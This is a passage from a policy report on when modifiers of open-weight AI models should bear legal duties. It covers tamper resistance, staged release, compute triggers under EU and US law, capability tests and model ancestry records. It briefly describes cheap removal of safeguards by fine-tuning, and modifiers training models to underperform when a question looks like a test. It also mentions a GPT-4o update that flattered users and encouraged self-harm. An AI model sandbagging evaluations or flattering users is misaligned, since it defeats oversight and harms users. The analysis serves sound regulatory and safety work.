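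Computer security is probably the least promising field for filtering. Attackers and defenders need much the same skills, and GLM-5.3 gained cyber ability as its coding improved, so excluding attack skills might also mean excluding much of what makes the model worth downloading. Casper and colleagues list this overlap as an open question. They also ask whether dangerous abilities can emerge from harmless training data. If they can, even a perfect filter would not be enough.

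Filtering mistakes are also hard to fix, because a developer may discover only at the end of a long training run that the filter let too much through, and might then have to pretrain the model again.

### Training a model to resist

Researchers have also tried to make released models hard to retrain by changing how developers train them. During training, some methods simulate attempts to undo a safeguard and reward the model when the safeguard holds. Others, called unlearning, try to erase chosen knowledge from a finished model. An early example, *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), protected an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 against biological and chemical misuse, and reported that the model could still learn economics from ordinary fine-tuning. If that held generally, a developer could block dangerous derivatives without blocking useful ones.

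O'Brien and colleagues later chose not to use the method because earlier studies had found that it struggled against fine-tuning, made the model less fluent and damaged other abilities. According to Casper and colleagues, inventors of defences across the field often report that they withstand thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, but the best methods last only several hundred steps when other researchers attack them. They also report that methods that last longer tend to reduce the model's general knowledge. Tse and colleagues add that unlearning has tended to conceal knowledge rather than remove it, and that reviewers can easily overestimate how durable a safeguard is.

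Part of the problem is that a model can be changed in so many ways. A defence against fine-tuning may fail against merging or distillation, and fine-tuning attacks can vary in their data, speed and length. Casper and colleagues found no testing system that covered the full range. *TamperBench* is one attempt at a common test, with many kinds of attack in a single toolkit. Better testing should make it harder for a developer to claim protection based on one favourable result.

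In July 2026, a post on Anthropic's alignment blog described models trained to keep selected abilities in separate modules, which the developer could leave out of the published version. Tse and colleagues note that this has worked only at small scale. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, the American company Thinking Machines says it is also investigating whether dangerous abilities can be separated from general intelligence. If the separation worked at full size, a developer could give vetted laboratories the complete model and everyone else the reduced one. A modifier could still try to teach the reduced model the missing abilities, as with a model trained on filtered data.

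*Beyond the Binary* (2026) calls safeguards built into open models promising but early-stage and technically demanding. Casper and colleagues write that, with enough data and training, a modifier can undo any safeguard, so the practical aim is to make doing so expensive. They estimate that even attacks lasting thousands of steps may now take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

### Choices at release

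Because built-in protection is weak, the decision to publish a model matters more. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the earlier version. It could not have done the same for the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which Casper and colleagues report has more than 3 million downloads a month. Copies already downloaded keep working, and a corrected version helps only those who choose to install it.

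A developer can test a worst-case derivative before releasing a model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Tse and colleagues recommend judging every frontier release by what a well-resourced outsider could make the model do. They would allow full release if even malicious variants posed an acceptable risk, restricted or gradual release if the risk were tolerable only with further precautions, and no release if the model crossed a red line. They would set the danger threshold lower for an open model than for a hosted one, because the developer cannot monitor how an open model is used.

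Few developers have reported a fine-tuning test of their models. Casper and colleagues read the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families from 2025, each from a different organisation. Six mentioned some safety-related selection of training data, and none mentioned training to resist tampering or release in stages. Only the gpt-oss documentation reported a fine-tuning test. The other nine families, including Z.ai's GLM-4.5, may have been tested without their developers reporting it.

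Passing such a test at release does not guarantee that later derivatives will be safe, because the weights remain in use for years and someone may find a better method or dataset in that time. Casper and colleagues cite a case in which a small amount of fine-tuning and longer reasoning took a model well beyond its advertised abilities.

Staged release gives a developer time to find problems and act on them before the last stage, when its control ends. Z.ai let vetted security partners evaluate GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then widened access, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Thinking Machines published the weights of its first model, Inkling, in July 2026 but held back those of a smaller version until it had tested them (Axios, *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model*, 2026). Early access also lets defenders prepare, which helps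 mainly in computer security.

A developer can also stop short of full release by publishing most of a model and keeping some of its layers on its own servers, but this makes the model slower, and researchers have easily reconstructed the hidden part when it was small. Encrypting the model so that it runs only with the developer's cooperation works for models with tens of millions of parameters, but even Llama 3.1 8B has hundreds of times more.

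Licence terms can prohibit weapons work or require modifiers to keep the safeguards, at almost no cost to the developer. A company with a reputation to protect will usually comply, but a criminal won't. Derivatives uploaded to sharing platforms also do not reliably keep the original restrictions, as Tse and colleagues note.

To enforce a licence, a developer would also have to recognise its own model under another name. Casper and colleagues describe techniques that infer a model's ancestry from its weights, and hidden marks that developers can plant in them. Common changes such as fine-tuning and merging can make many of these marks undetectable, and tracing ancestry across a whole platform like Hugging Face would mean comparing millions of pairs of models.

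The surest protection is to keep the weights closed and let customers fine-tune the model on the developer's own servers. The developer can then screen the training data, test each derivative, monitor its use and withdraw access. These controls can fail, but the developer can still respond when they do. *TamperBench* cites work in which customers weakened the safeguards of hosted models with training data that passed the provider's checks, and *Beyond the Binary* notes that users can still use prompts to make heavily protected closed models misbehave.

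A developer that keeps its weights closed loses customers who must run a model on their own premises, and outside researchers lose the access that lets them find flaws. Monitoring fine-tuning offers no protection if the weights are also public. Thinking Machines offers Inkling both as a download and through its hosted fine-tuning service, so anyone who expected the service to turn them away could use the download instead. Keeping one model closed also doesn't stop a determined modifier from using another open model.

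### What an original developer can foresee

The Commission's reasoning implies that an original developer can foresee the effects of modifications that use less than one-third of the original model's training compute. Whether that is realistic depends more on what a modification changes than on how much compute it uses.

The loss of refusals is foreseeable. Given the experience of recent years, it is unreasonable for a developer to assume that its model's refusals will survive publication. The recovery of hidden knowledge is nearly as foreseeable.

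New skills that a model gains from modification are harder to anticipate. A developer can test this by fine-tuning its model on public material in a few dangerous fields, and OpenAI's result for cyberattack gave it reasonable grounds to expect little from small specialised runs on that model. But a developer can't test a company's private data, training methods that nobody has invented yet, or every combination of derivative, search tool and software. Williams and colleagues would place the main duty on original developers, yet consider it unlikely that they can predict or mitigate the risks of every possible modification. Tse and colleagues ask developers to consider a whole range of possible variants instead of a single product. This takes less foresight, because it means estimating how bad the worst plausible variant could be without knowing which variants people will make.

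On that standard, a careful, well-funded developer can foresee a good deal, at least for a year or so after release. But the evidence doesn't show that its foresight ends at one-third of the original training compute. A fine-tuning run using 0.03% of that compute on rare, well-chosen data might surprise the developer more than a run using 30% on ordinary text. At a small fraction of 1%, the safeguards that researchers have studied either failed or were not tested. The Commission's inference is most convincing for a modification as large as Cursor's.

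A developer who foresees a dangerous derivative of an open model can act on that forecast only before publication, by changing the model, delaying it or keeping it closed. Who is responsible for a harmful modification after publication is unsettled, and Tse and colleagues leave the question open.

Because small increases in risk can add up across releases, Tse and colleagues suggest that developers review their release thresholds periodically. A developer that looks only at its own model would miss the cumulative increase.

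All of this assumes that the developer looks for dangers. For models well below the frontier, such as the one Portcullis downloaded, even Tse and colleagues recommend only light measures.

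## Whether a better trigger could be written and enforced

An original developer can't rule out dangerous derivatives of an open model, and the developer of a smaller model has no duty to look for them. Any further duty would have to fall on modifiers, and only on the few whose changes matter. Lawmakers would need a trigger that a firm can check before it publishes a model and that an authority can check afterwards. Several governments have written triggers for powerful AI models, but most are based on the amount of computing used, and few make clear who is responsible once another company trains the model further.

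### What existing laws count

| Rule | What it counts | Line | Whom it reaches | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Commission guidelines | Compute of the modification as a share of the original's | One-third | The modifier | In use since 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | Compute of the original training plus later modifications | 10²⁶ FLOP | Whoever trained the model, with heavier duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | In force since January 2026 |
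| New York, RAISE Act as amended | The same as California | 10²⁶ FLOP | The same as California | Applies from 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | The same as California | 10²⁶ FLOP | Developers of such models, with heavier duties for large ones | Applies from 1 January 2027 |
| California, SB 1047 | Compute and cost, with a separate line for fine-tuning | 10²⁶ FLOP and $100 million; for fine-tuning, 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and $10 million | The original developer or a very large fine-tuner | Vetoed in 2024 |
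| US, Executive Order 14110 | Compute, with a lower line for models trained on biological sequences | 10²⁶ FLOP, or 10²³ for biological sequences | The company developing the model | Revoked in 2025 |
| China, interim measures on generative AI | The kind of service offered to the public | Ability to shape opinion or mobilise people | The company offering the service | In force since 2023 |
| EU, ban on certain sexual imagery | What the system makes | None | Suppliers of such systems | Applies from 2 December 2026 |

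Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025). The law covers "frontier models", meaning general models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. According to the unofficial copy in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), this total includes compute used for the original training run, later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and other "material modifications the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". The statute does not specify whether "the developer" must be the company that originally trained the model.

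Suppose one company trains and publishes a model with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and an unconnected company trains it further with another 2 × 10²⁵. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reads the law as counting cumulative compute, which would put the result, at 1.1 × 10²⁶, above the 10²⁶ threshold for a frontier model. But the duties fall on a "frontier developer", a person who "has used, or intends to use" at least the threshold amount of computing to train it. Neither company used that much, so the law, read literally, would cover a frontier model that has no frontier developer. The Commission's guidelines leave the same gap at 10²⁵ FLOP.

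A broader reading would count the compute from the original training run toward the modifier's total. Anyone who fine-tuned a model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, even briefly, would then be a frontier developer. They would have to publish a transparency report before releasing a "substantially modified version" and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The legislature seems unlikely to have meant this, because the Act's findings refer to not burdening smaller companies behind the frontier.

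The Act also does not define "material" or "substantially modified", and has large developers explain in their own safety frameworks when a change is big enough to require a new report. Reportable incidents include unauthorised modification of a frontier model's weights that leads to death or injury. If an open licence permits modification, changing the weights may not be "unauthorised", even if the resulting model causes harm.

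New York's RAISE Act originally covered one kind of cheap derivative, any model made from a frontier model through knowledge distillation, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). An amendment removed that clause. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amending bill, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeats California's sentence about "the developer" word for word, so it has the same ambiguity.

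Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes the memorandum Governor Kathy Hochul wrote when she approved the original Act. The memorandum says that if "an unaffiliated third party" has modified a frontier model, the developer's incident report may describe the limits of what the developer knows. This assumes that original developers will report incidents involving other people's derivatives, but the memorandum does not explain how they would learn of those incidents.

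Illinois became the first state to require independent safety audits when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes the same cumulative count of computing as in California. Under an amendment from the Illinois General Assembly, the original developer would not be responsible for a derivative made by an unaffiliated person, and that person would be a frontier developer if they met the definition "with respect to that modified or derivative version". An engrossed version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315*, omits those sentences from its definition of a frontier developer, so a modifier would have to check whether the signed Act includes them. Even the amendment does not specify how much of the computing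 the modifier must have done itself.

SB 1047, the vetoed Californian bill, handled this better. Pistillo and Villalobos explain that fine-tuning a covered model would have created a new covered model if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and cost more than $10 million. Anything smaller would have produced a "covered model derivative", a category that also included unmodified copies and copies combined with other software. The fine-tuning compute threshold was 30% of the bill's main threshold, close to the Commission's one-third, but because it was fixed, it would have been only 7.5% of the compute used to train a 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP model. A May 2024 draft came closer to testing ability. It would have covered models trained with enough compute that they could reasonably be expected to match a 10²⁶ FLOP model of 2024 on common benchmarks. The final version replaced this with fixed numbers.

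Pistillo and Villalobos found it unclear whether Executive Order 14110 counted fine-tuning. Its lower compute threshold applied to models trained "primarily" on biological sequence data, and whether a fine-tuned model fits that description depends on which stages of training are counted. A language model fine-tuned only on DNA sequences was still trained mostly on ordinary text if all stages are counted together.

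China's interim measures require a security assessment and a filing from any company that offers the public a generative AI service able to shape opinion or mobilise people. These duties depend on the service rather than the model's size, so a small adapted model can fall under them. The rules mainly concern the content a service provides to the public, and they are poorly suited to derivatives distributed only as weights. Pistillo and Villalobos also cite a 2024 proposal by Chinese scholars to single out foundation models by their compute, parameters or scale of use.

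All the American thresholds are far above the compute used to train the models that small firms adapt, since 10²⁶ FLOP is about 140 times what Meta used for Llama 3.1 8B. The findings in California's Act state that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that more legislation may be needed then. The state's Department of Technology must recommend by January 2027, and every year after, whether to update the Act's definitions, and must consider whether outsiders could verify who is covered.

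The American laws do define the harm they cover in terms of skill. In California, catastrophic risk includes "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a biological or chemical weapon. The definition excludes information that is publicly accessible in similar form from "a source other than a foundation model". A developer can therefore argue that a library or a search engine already provides the information, but not that a rival's open model does. If a trigger for modifiers used this definition, they could not excuse a release by pointing to earlier ones.

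### Fifteen candidate criteria

Williams and colleagues want a criterion that tracks risk, is easy to measure, is hard to game and does not catch too many people. Their appendix weighs fifteen possible criteria, and none meets all four conditions.

They rate nine of the fifteen as relatively easy to measure, including the modifier's revenue or headcount, its control over the weights, and the modification's cost and use of computing or data. A firm can look most of these up before it starts work. But a firm's size is a poor guide to risk, although California and New York use revenue to decide which firms get the heavier duties. Thresholds based on cost or compute miss inexpensive changes such as removing safeguards, and a modifier can stop training just below them.

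Criteria tied more closely to the danger are harder to apply. One is whether the modified model can do new tasks or has improved markedly on standard tests. Another is whether the original developer's safety case still holds for the new version. Williams and colleagues object that nobody can assess these until after the modification. That would be a serious flaw in a rule about training but a much smaller one in a rule about publication, because a firm can test the finished model before uploading the weights.

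The type of training data falls between these groups. A rule might apply to anyone who fine-tunes on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear material, and a firm would know in advance whether it was doing so. Williams and colleagues doubt that anyone could separate such material cleanly from general biology. They also consider converting any improvement in a model into the extra training compute that would have produced it. This would put every technique on the same scale, but the figure is difficult to measure and interpret.

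One criterion would apply only where the original developer cannot monitor modifications. This would push modifiers towards hosted models, and Williams and colleagues expect complaints that it unfairly penalises open source.

Their own sketch combines several criteria in three questions. Is the original model already regulated? Has the modifier knowingly altered its safeguards in a significant way? If not, does the modifier have other reasons to believe that the change could have created unacceptable risk? A regulator could list signs that should prompt this belief, such as a warning from the original developer, a significant gain on tasks from high-risk fields, or a large amount of compute. They suggest initially setting the compute level as high as 10% of the threshold that brings original developers under regulation. The EU's threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP, so the level would be 10²⁴ FLOP, more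 than 4,000 times what Cisco used for its first security model. For small modifications, the gain in skill is the sign that matters.

A rule could exempt someone who removes a model's safeguards if the developer has shown that the model could not pose an unacceptable risk without them. Worst-case testing, such as OpenAI's for gpt-oss, would then benefit everyone who later modifies the model, which would give small firms a reason to prefer models that have been tested this way.

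The trigger's weak point is the phrase "reasons to believe". A firm that never tests its model for attack skills has fewer reasons to believe the model has them, so the wording discourages testing. Lawmakers could avoid this by listing facts that trigger a duty to test, regardless of what the modifier believes.

### How a test of changed behaviour would run

The most detailed proposal for such a test is a study by Pacchiardi and colleagues, published by the EU's Joint Research Centre. They are outside experts, and their study does not represent the Commission's position. They ask when a modified model behaves so differently from the original that the law should treat it as a new one. They propose no numerical threshold because they regard choosing one as a policy decision.

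Their preferred version adds up a model's changes in four broad domains, using questions rated by how much of each ability they require. *A Framework for the Categorisation of General-Purpose AI Models* groups these abilities into searching material for relevant information, understanding and composing language, forming and learning abstract concepts, and reasoning with numbers and logic. Testers run the original and the derivative on the same questions and estimate each model's level in each domain from how its success rate changes as the questions get harder.

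The sum uses absolute differences, so a loss counts as much as a gain. The drug-only version of TxGemma could count as a "new" model because it lost breadth, while a narrow gain in a model specialized in security might barely change the sum. Used alone, the test could classify a careless hobbyist as a provider but miss a careful attacker.

The narrower version compares the two models' answers one by one. It uses a measure called CAPA, for chance-adjusted probability agreement:

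κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracy would agree by chance. A score of 1 means the models always make the same choice, and 0 means they agree no more often than chance. The full measure uses the probability each model gives to every option, while a simpler form uses only the option each model picks.

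Suppose the original model answers 60 of 100 four-option questions correctly, and the derivative answers the same 60 and 20 more correctly. On the 20 that both get wrong, they pick the same wrong option 12 times, so they agree on 72 questions, or 0.72. By chance, they would both be right 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 of the time and would share a wrong option 0.4 × 0.2 ÷ 3 ≈ 0.03 of the time, about 0.51 in all. That gives κ ≈ (0.72 − 0.51) ÷ (1 − 0.51) ≈ 0.43. If a regulator had set the cut-off at 0.5, the derivative would count as a new model.

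Suppose instead that the derivative got worse, with only 40 of the original 60 right. If the models again share a wrong option on 60% of the questions that both miss, κ is about 0.47, so this derivative would also be a new model, because CAPA measures difference rather than improvement. Its advantage is that a regulator can choose the questions. If the questions covered attacking computers, and the rule also required the score to have gone up, CAPA would test for one dangerous skill.

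Pacchiardi and colleagues call direct testing "moderately burdensome". A question-and-answer test takes very little computing. An 8-billion-parameter model reading and answering 10,000 questions at 1,000 tokens each needs about 1.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, a small fraction of 1% of even a modest fine-tuning run. But such questions measure knowledge, and knowledge scores overstated practical help in the laboratory trial with beginners. Testing whether a model can carry out a long attack costs more but is still cheap. The UK AI Security Institute estimates $46 per attempt with GLM-5.2, or $460 for ten attempts.

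Getting the expertise and access would be far harder for a small firm. Testers keep the best questions on weapons and attacks secret because anyone could train a model on published questions, and some would help an attacker directly. A firm with six employees can't hold that material, so a government institute or an approved laboratory would have to run the tests, with enough staff that a modifier did not wait months for a result.

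Modifiers could also game the test:

- They could train the model to answer badly whenever a question looks like a test. Testers can try to undo this with a little extra training of their own, which adds to the cost.
- They could publish a harmless derivative and, separately, a small LoRA add-on that contains the skill. Testers would have to examine the combination that users will actually run.
- They could make many small changes, each compared with the previous version. A rule that always compares with the earliest ancestor prevents this, as long as somebody knows what that ancestor was.
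- They could put the skill in the software around the model. Pacchiardi and colleagues do not count better instructions, tools or scaffolding as changes to the model, although much of what OpenAI's retrained gpt-oss gained in biology came from using a browser.

Direct testing would be less necessary if a simple quantity predicted its result. Pacchiardi and colleagues outline an experiment to look for one. Researchers would apply a common method, such as supervised fine-tuning with LoRA, to several models, varying the compute and the amount and variety of data. They would then measure how far behaviour changed and check whether any of these quantities predicted the change. If one did, a regulator could set a threshold on it. Pacchiardi and colleagues think that studying a few popular methods would cover most derivatives. To inform a rule on dangerous skills, the experiment would need tests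 from the dangerous fields in place of the four broad domains.

### A ban on what a system makes

The Digital Omnibus, which postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties, also bans AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The ban applies from 2 December 2026. It has no compute threshold and does not depend on whether a modified model counts as "new", so it applies equally to a large company and to someone who adapts an open image model for this purpose with very little training.

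The ban covers systems, and a file of weights alone is a model, so someone who uploads only weights may argue that the ban does not apply to them. That argument no longer works once they offer the model through a website or an app.

The approach works because authorities can judge such a system by its output. Child sexual abuse material is never lawful. Intimate images are a little harder to judge because they may be lawful if the adult shown consented, but a tool that undresses anyone in a photograph without checking for consent is easy to recognise.

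An investigator cannot tell from a working software attack whether it was made for crime. A tester hired to break into a company's network needs the same attack as a criminal, and the code does not show whether the company gave permission. Vaccine laboratories and makers of biological weapons also share many procedures. A ban on models "for" crime would cover a chatbot that its seller advertises to criminals, as the sellers of WormGPT and FraudGPT did, but not the same model labelled "for authorised testing only".

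The image ban's approach might still work for the few skills that almost nobody needs for lawful work, such as helping someone release a toxic agent in a crowded place. But unlike with the image ban, an authority would need a way to show that a model had the skill without publishing the proof.

### Four triggers and two derivatives

Suppose that a hospital and Portcullis, the hypothetical firm in Ghent, each train a copy of the same open model with 8 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens, using a thousandth of the original compute. The hospital trains on its discharge letters and supplies the result to a neighbouring hospital. Portcullis trains on material about exploiting software flaws and publishes the weights, and its model becomes much better at attacking computers. It is still unsettled whether so little training could achieve this with a strong modern base model, but a trigger has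 to work if it can.

| Trigger | Hospital assistant | Security-attack specialist | What it misses | Work for modifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute share of one-third | Free | Free | Every cheap change | One calculation |
| Measured capability | Free, once a test has found no dangerous gain | Caught | Skills without a test, and skills that the model hides | A test for everyone |
| Type of training data | Free or caught, depending on the wording | Caught | Skill from general training or merging | A review of the data |
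| Prohibited use | Free | Free until someone offers or uses it for crime | Dangerous models with a lawful purpose | Almost none |

No threshold based on compute share can separate these two models, because they used the same amount of compute. A threshold low enough to cover Portcullis would also cover the hospital's model.

A capability test separates dangerous modifications from harmless ones, but a hospital that makes a harmless one has to take the test too, and might fail it unfairly. Harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, so the hospital's version may answer questions about poisons that the original declined. Its score would then jump from near zero although it had learned nothing new about poisons. Testers should therefore compare a modified model with a copy of the original whose refusals they have removed.

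The choice of baseline matters even more for Portcullis, whose model may be far ahead of its base but still behind the best general open model of the same month. Comparing the model with its base is simpler for a rule about who is responsible, since it measures what the modifier did, but comparing it with the best open model better shows whether the duty would reduce harm. A regulator could use the base to decide who must report a result, and the general state of open models to decide whether safety duties should follow.

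A trigger based on training data is easy to apply and would cover Portcullis before it published anything. It would also cover Cisco, whose first security model was trained to classify flaws for defenders. If loosely worded, it could cover the hospital too, because its letters mention infections, overdoses and radiotherapy. A trigger worded as "contains biological data" would cover those letters, but one worded as "selected to improve skill in handling dangerous pathogens" would not. The narrower wording depends on intent, which a modifier can misstate, though an authority could act on false statements in a record.

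The data trigger's larger weakness is that a model can gain dangerous skills from training data that doesn't look dangerous. This may have happened with GLM-5.3, whose developer's account suggests that it gained much of its attack skill from long practice at ordinary software work. Cursor's models raise the same question. A compute share is useful here as an additional screen, because a large run on general coding is easy to recognise by its size.

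Under a rule on prohibited uses, neither party has to do anything on the day it releases its model. The hospital may acquire duties later because, as CERRE points out, a change of use can move a system into a higher risk class under the AI Act. If the neighbouring hospital used the letter-writer to rank emergency patients, that use would make it a high-risk system, even without any training.

These results favour a combination over any single trigger. A law could require modifiers to test a model before publishing it if they select data to improve a skill on a published list, advertise such a skill, or use more than a few per cent of the original model's compute. Safety duties would apply only if the modified model beat the original, with the original's refusals removed, by a stated margin. The hospital would only have to check the list. Portcullis would have to test and would probably take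 on duties. Cisco would also have to test, as would many other firms that help defenders, which is the main drawback of this design. It would still miss merging, add-ons that a modifier publishes separately, and modifiers who lie.

### Finding the derivatives

Pistillo and Villalobos report more than 80,000 modified versions of Llama on Hugging Face, and Williams and colleagues report more than 900,000 models of all kinds there. Both counts predate most of the open models of 2025 and 2026, so today's totals are certainly higher. The counts also leave out every derivative that people keep on their own computers.

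Testing every Llama derivative for attack skill would be expensive but not unreasonably so. Having each of the 80,000 models attempt a long simulated attack ten times would cost about $950,000 at the AI Security Institute's price for running DeepSeek V4-Pro, and about $37 million at its price for GLM-5.2. If a screen by training data cut the list to 1%, the cost would fall to between about $10,000 and $370,000. These sums cover only the computing, and skilled people would have to check the results, but money is still a smaller obstacle than knowing which models to test.

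To enforce a better trigger, an authority would need records of which model each modified model was built from. Williams and colleagues suggest requiring such records, by analogy with EU food law. A useful record would be about a page long and contain information the modifier already has: the exact version of the parent model, the kind and amount of new data, the compute used, and any test results.

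If an evaluator finds that a popular security model can attack hospital equipment, the authority could use records of model ancestry to list the models built from it and ask their makers to check them. Without those records, it could try to infer ancestry from the weights, but this is unreliable after models are merged and slow across a whole repository. Records would also settle which ancestor to use as the baseline in a test.

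An honest firm will fill in the form, but an anonymous uploader may leave it blank or name the wrong parent model, and a fine can't be enforced against someone known only by an account name and a discarded e-mail address. The host is then the only party that an authority can reach, but hosts are not providers under the Commission's guidelines. Williams and colleagues leave open whether rules should apply to hosts, and suggest in passing that governments could encourage hosts to adopt guidance.

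Hugging Face already lets uploaders name a model's parent and say whether the new version is a fine-tune, an add-on or a merger, and it lets them require users to request access before downloading. A host could go further without testing every file:

- make the record of descent compulsory before a model becomes public;
- ask for a verified identity when the record or the description mentions a listed skill;
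- send such models to an approved tester and delay publication until the result arrives;
- remove a model after a credible report, and flag the other versions that name it as their parent.

Some of the burden of these measures would fall on people who do nothing wrong. Security researchers sometimes need anonymity, small non-profit hosts have no staff for identity checks, and an automatic search for alarming words would block many defensive tools. Requiring the record is the least intrusive step, and it would also make later decisions less arbitrary.

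Under present law, a host has little reason to act against a model like Portcullis's. The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to let people report illegal content, and a host that knows about such content and leaves it online can lose its protection from liability. But Portcullis's model is probably not illegal content, since a modifier below the one-third threshold normally has no duties to break. A host that removed it could rely only on its own terms of use. The intimate-image ban should give hosts a stronger legal basis for removing the models it covers. A testing duty would do the same for security and biology, because publishing a listed kind of model without a test result would be a breach, and a host could spot the breach from the missing result.

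Removing a model from a repository would not affect copies that people had already downloaded, and a determined uploader could move to a file-sharing network or a host in another country. The model would then be harder to find, which would hinder casual misusers more than organised groups. Honest firms depend on the large repositories because their customers look there, so a rule that those hosts enforced would cover most commercial modifiers, even if the hosts never identified the anonymous ones.
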